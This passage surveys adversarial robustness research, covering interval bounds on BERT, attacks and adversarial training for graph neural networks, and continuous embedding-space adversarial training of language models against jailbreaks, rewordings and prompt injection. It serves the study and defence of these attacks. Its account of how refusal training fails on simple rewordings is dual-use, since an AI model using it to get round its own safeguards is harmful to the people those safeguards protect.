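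Network depth limits the use of interval bounds. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they become too loose to use on BERT, a much deeper language model than the networks above. The paper's own method certified 76.45% on IMDB.

### Graphs

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network, using each node's features and those of its neighbours. The attacker adds or deletes a limited number of edges. The citation network CoraML has 2,485 nodes, so it has about 3.1 million possible edges. If the attacker changes 253 of them, 5% of the number in the original graph, there are more than $10^{1100}$ ways to choose which ones.

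PGD for graphs lets each possible edge change take a value between 0 and 1. After each gradient step, it projects these values so that they add up to no more than the number of changes allowed. At the end, it treats them as probabilities, samples several real graphs and keeps the most damaging one. The gradient steps can raise the loss on graphs with fractional edge changes without leading to a real graph whose loss is nearly as high.

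Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, found that most evaluations had an even simpler flaw. Researchers made their attacks for an undefended network and then transferred them to the defended one. Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked seven well-known defences directly, adapting the attack to each. A summary measure of robustness across attack budgets fell by 40% on average, and almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended network. For attacks on a single node, a greedy search that tried every possible edge change and kept the best one at each step usually beat PGD.

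None of the seven defences used adversarial training. Mujkanovic and colleagues left it out partly because its reported gains seemed to come from other techniques. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) confirmed this for an influential earlier method. Earlier studies had tested networks on nodes already in the training graph, so a defender could achieve perfect robustness by storing the clean graph and ignoring the attacker's version. Most of the earlier method's gain came from training on the network's own guesses for the test nodes, which leaked information about the clean graph.

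Gosch and colleagues therefore kept the test nodes out of training. They also used a more flexible network, GPRGNN, which learns how much weight to give neighbours at each distance. The table compares GPRGNN with a standard graph network on Citeseer, another citation network. The attack is a version of PGD that works on one random set of edges at a time, with a budget of 25%.

| Network and training | Unaltered graph | Under gradient attack | Certified, 3 added edges | Certified, 5 deleted edges |
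|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary | 72.0% | 38.0% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Standard, adversarial | 72.0% | 43.8% | 11.8% | 16.2% |
| GPRGNN, ordinary | 74.2% | 45.9% | 44.1% | 46.1% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial | 72.6% | 64.3% | 70.7% | 70.7% |

Training and evaluation used the same relaxed attack, so the certificates are better evidence than the accuracy under attack. Adversarial training raised GPRGNN's certified accuracy by about 25 points, so at least some of the robustness is real. But the certificates cover far fewer edge changes than the attack is allowed to make. They also apply to a majority vote over many randomly altered copies of the graph, rather than to the network itself. The guarantees are statistical, with a 5% significance level.

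Some of the robustness may come from using the graph less. Changing edges can't affect a network that ignores them, and on a small example GPRGNN learned to ignore them almost entirely when the attacker could rewire a node's whole neighbourhood. Limiting the changes at each node prevented this.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues then showed that the relaxed attack was far from the worst case. Their attack, EvA, uses no gradients and instead keeps a population of lists of edge changes, combines the most damaging lists and alters them at random. On CoraML with a 10% budget, a standard network trained without a defence had an accuracy of 58.5% under the gradient attack and 42.0% under EvA. EvA also lowered accuracy more on adversarially trained networks, so evaluations like those of Gosch and colleagues probably overestimate robustness at large budgets. However, training on EvA's perturbations added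 no significant robustness.

Results for single nodes suggest that interactions between edges are part of the reason. The gradient attack did better when it could change only one edge, but EvA did better with two or more. With up to ten changes, the gradient attack failed on 16 nodes and EvA on two. EvA also benefits from minimising accuracy directly. The same kind of search, when used to maximise cross-entropy instead, left accuracy at 68.8%, making it a weaker attack than the gradient attack.

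### Language models

The defender of a language model wants it to refuse harmful requests however the attacker words them. Searching over text at each training step takes a lot of computation. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) instead trained models on small continuous perturbations of the prompt's embeddings, which they found with ten signed gradient steps, much like PGD. Their training used about 1/299 as much computation as an earlier method that searched over text. According to *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), other researchers have perturbed the model's hidden layers.

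Each token (a word or piece of a word) has an embedding, so every prompt of a given length is a point in the continuous space of embedding sequences of that length. Training covers only a small ball around each token's embedding, with a radius of 5% to 10% of the average embedding's size. Another token lies inside that ball only if its embedding is nearly identical. Text that the attacker adds to the prompt is outside the set because it changes the prompt's length.

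Even a perfect defence over these balls would therefore guarantee nothing about most other prompts. Jia and colleagues instead used boxes constructed to contain every permitted substitute. Xhonneux and colleagues state that they are testing whether robustness to continuous perturbations extrapolates to text.

On five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, the training substantially improved resistance to three kinds of text attack while keeping the models useful. In the best cases, no attack succeeded. But the tests used only 40 harmful requests, and zero successes out of 40 is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%, at 95% confidence.

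Later results are mixed:

- **Rewording.** Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, report that adversarially trained models still fail on simple rewordings. They blame training data that covers too few kinds of prompt, and got much better results by combining continuous perturbations with more varied generated prompts.
- **Mixed training.** *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 method, MixAT, that improved on continuous training by adding some text attacks.
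- **Prompt injection.** *SecPO* (2026) deals with malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. In six trials on one 8-billion-parameter model, continuous training left attack success rates of 2.2% to 7.0%, compared with 1.8% for training on fixed text examples.

The failures on reworded prompts show that the balls are a poor substitute for the threat set the defender cares about. Those prompts lie outside the balls, so the failures are not evidence that the gradient search missed anything within them. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why embedding perturbations help against text attacks, but it analyses a simplified model with a linear embedding and does not bound the worst case for a real model.

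Nobody knows how far these evaluations are from the worst case. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ ways to write just 20 tokens, so checking them all is infeasible. Interval bounds already fail on BERT, which is far smaller than the models above. The training objective adds a further gap, because Xhonneux and colleagues' search targets one harmful answer per request, and a perturbation that fails to produce that answer may produce another. Researchers also haven't agreed on which rewordings a threat set should include. An attack success rate of 2% is therefore only a lower bound on the share of requests for which some wording would succeed.
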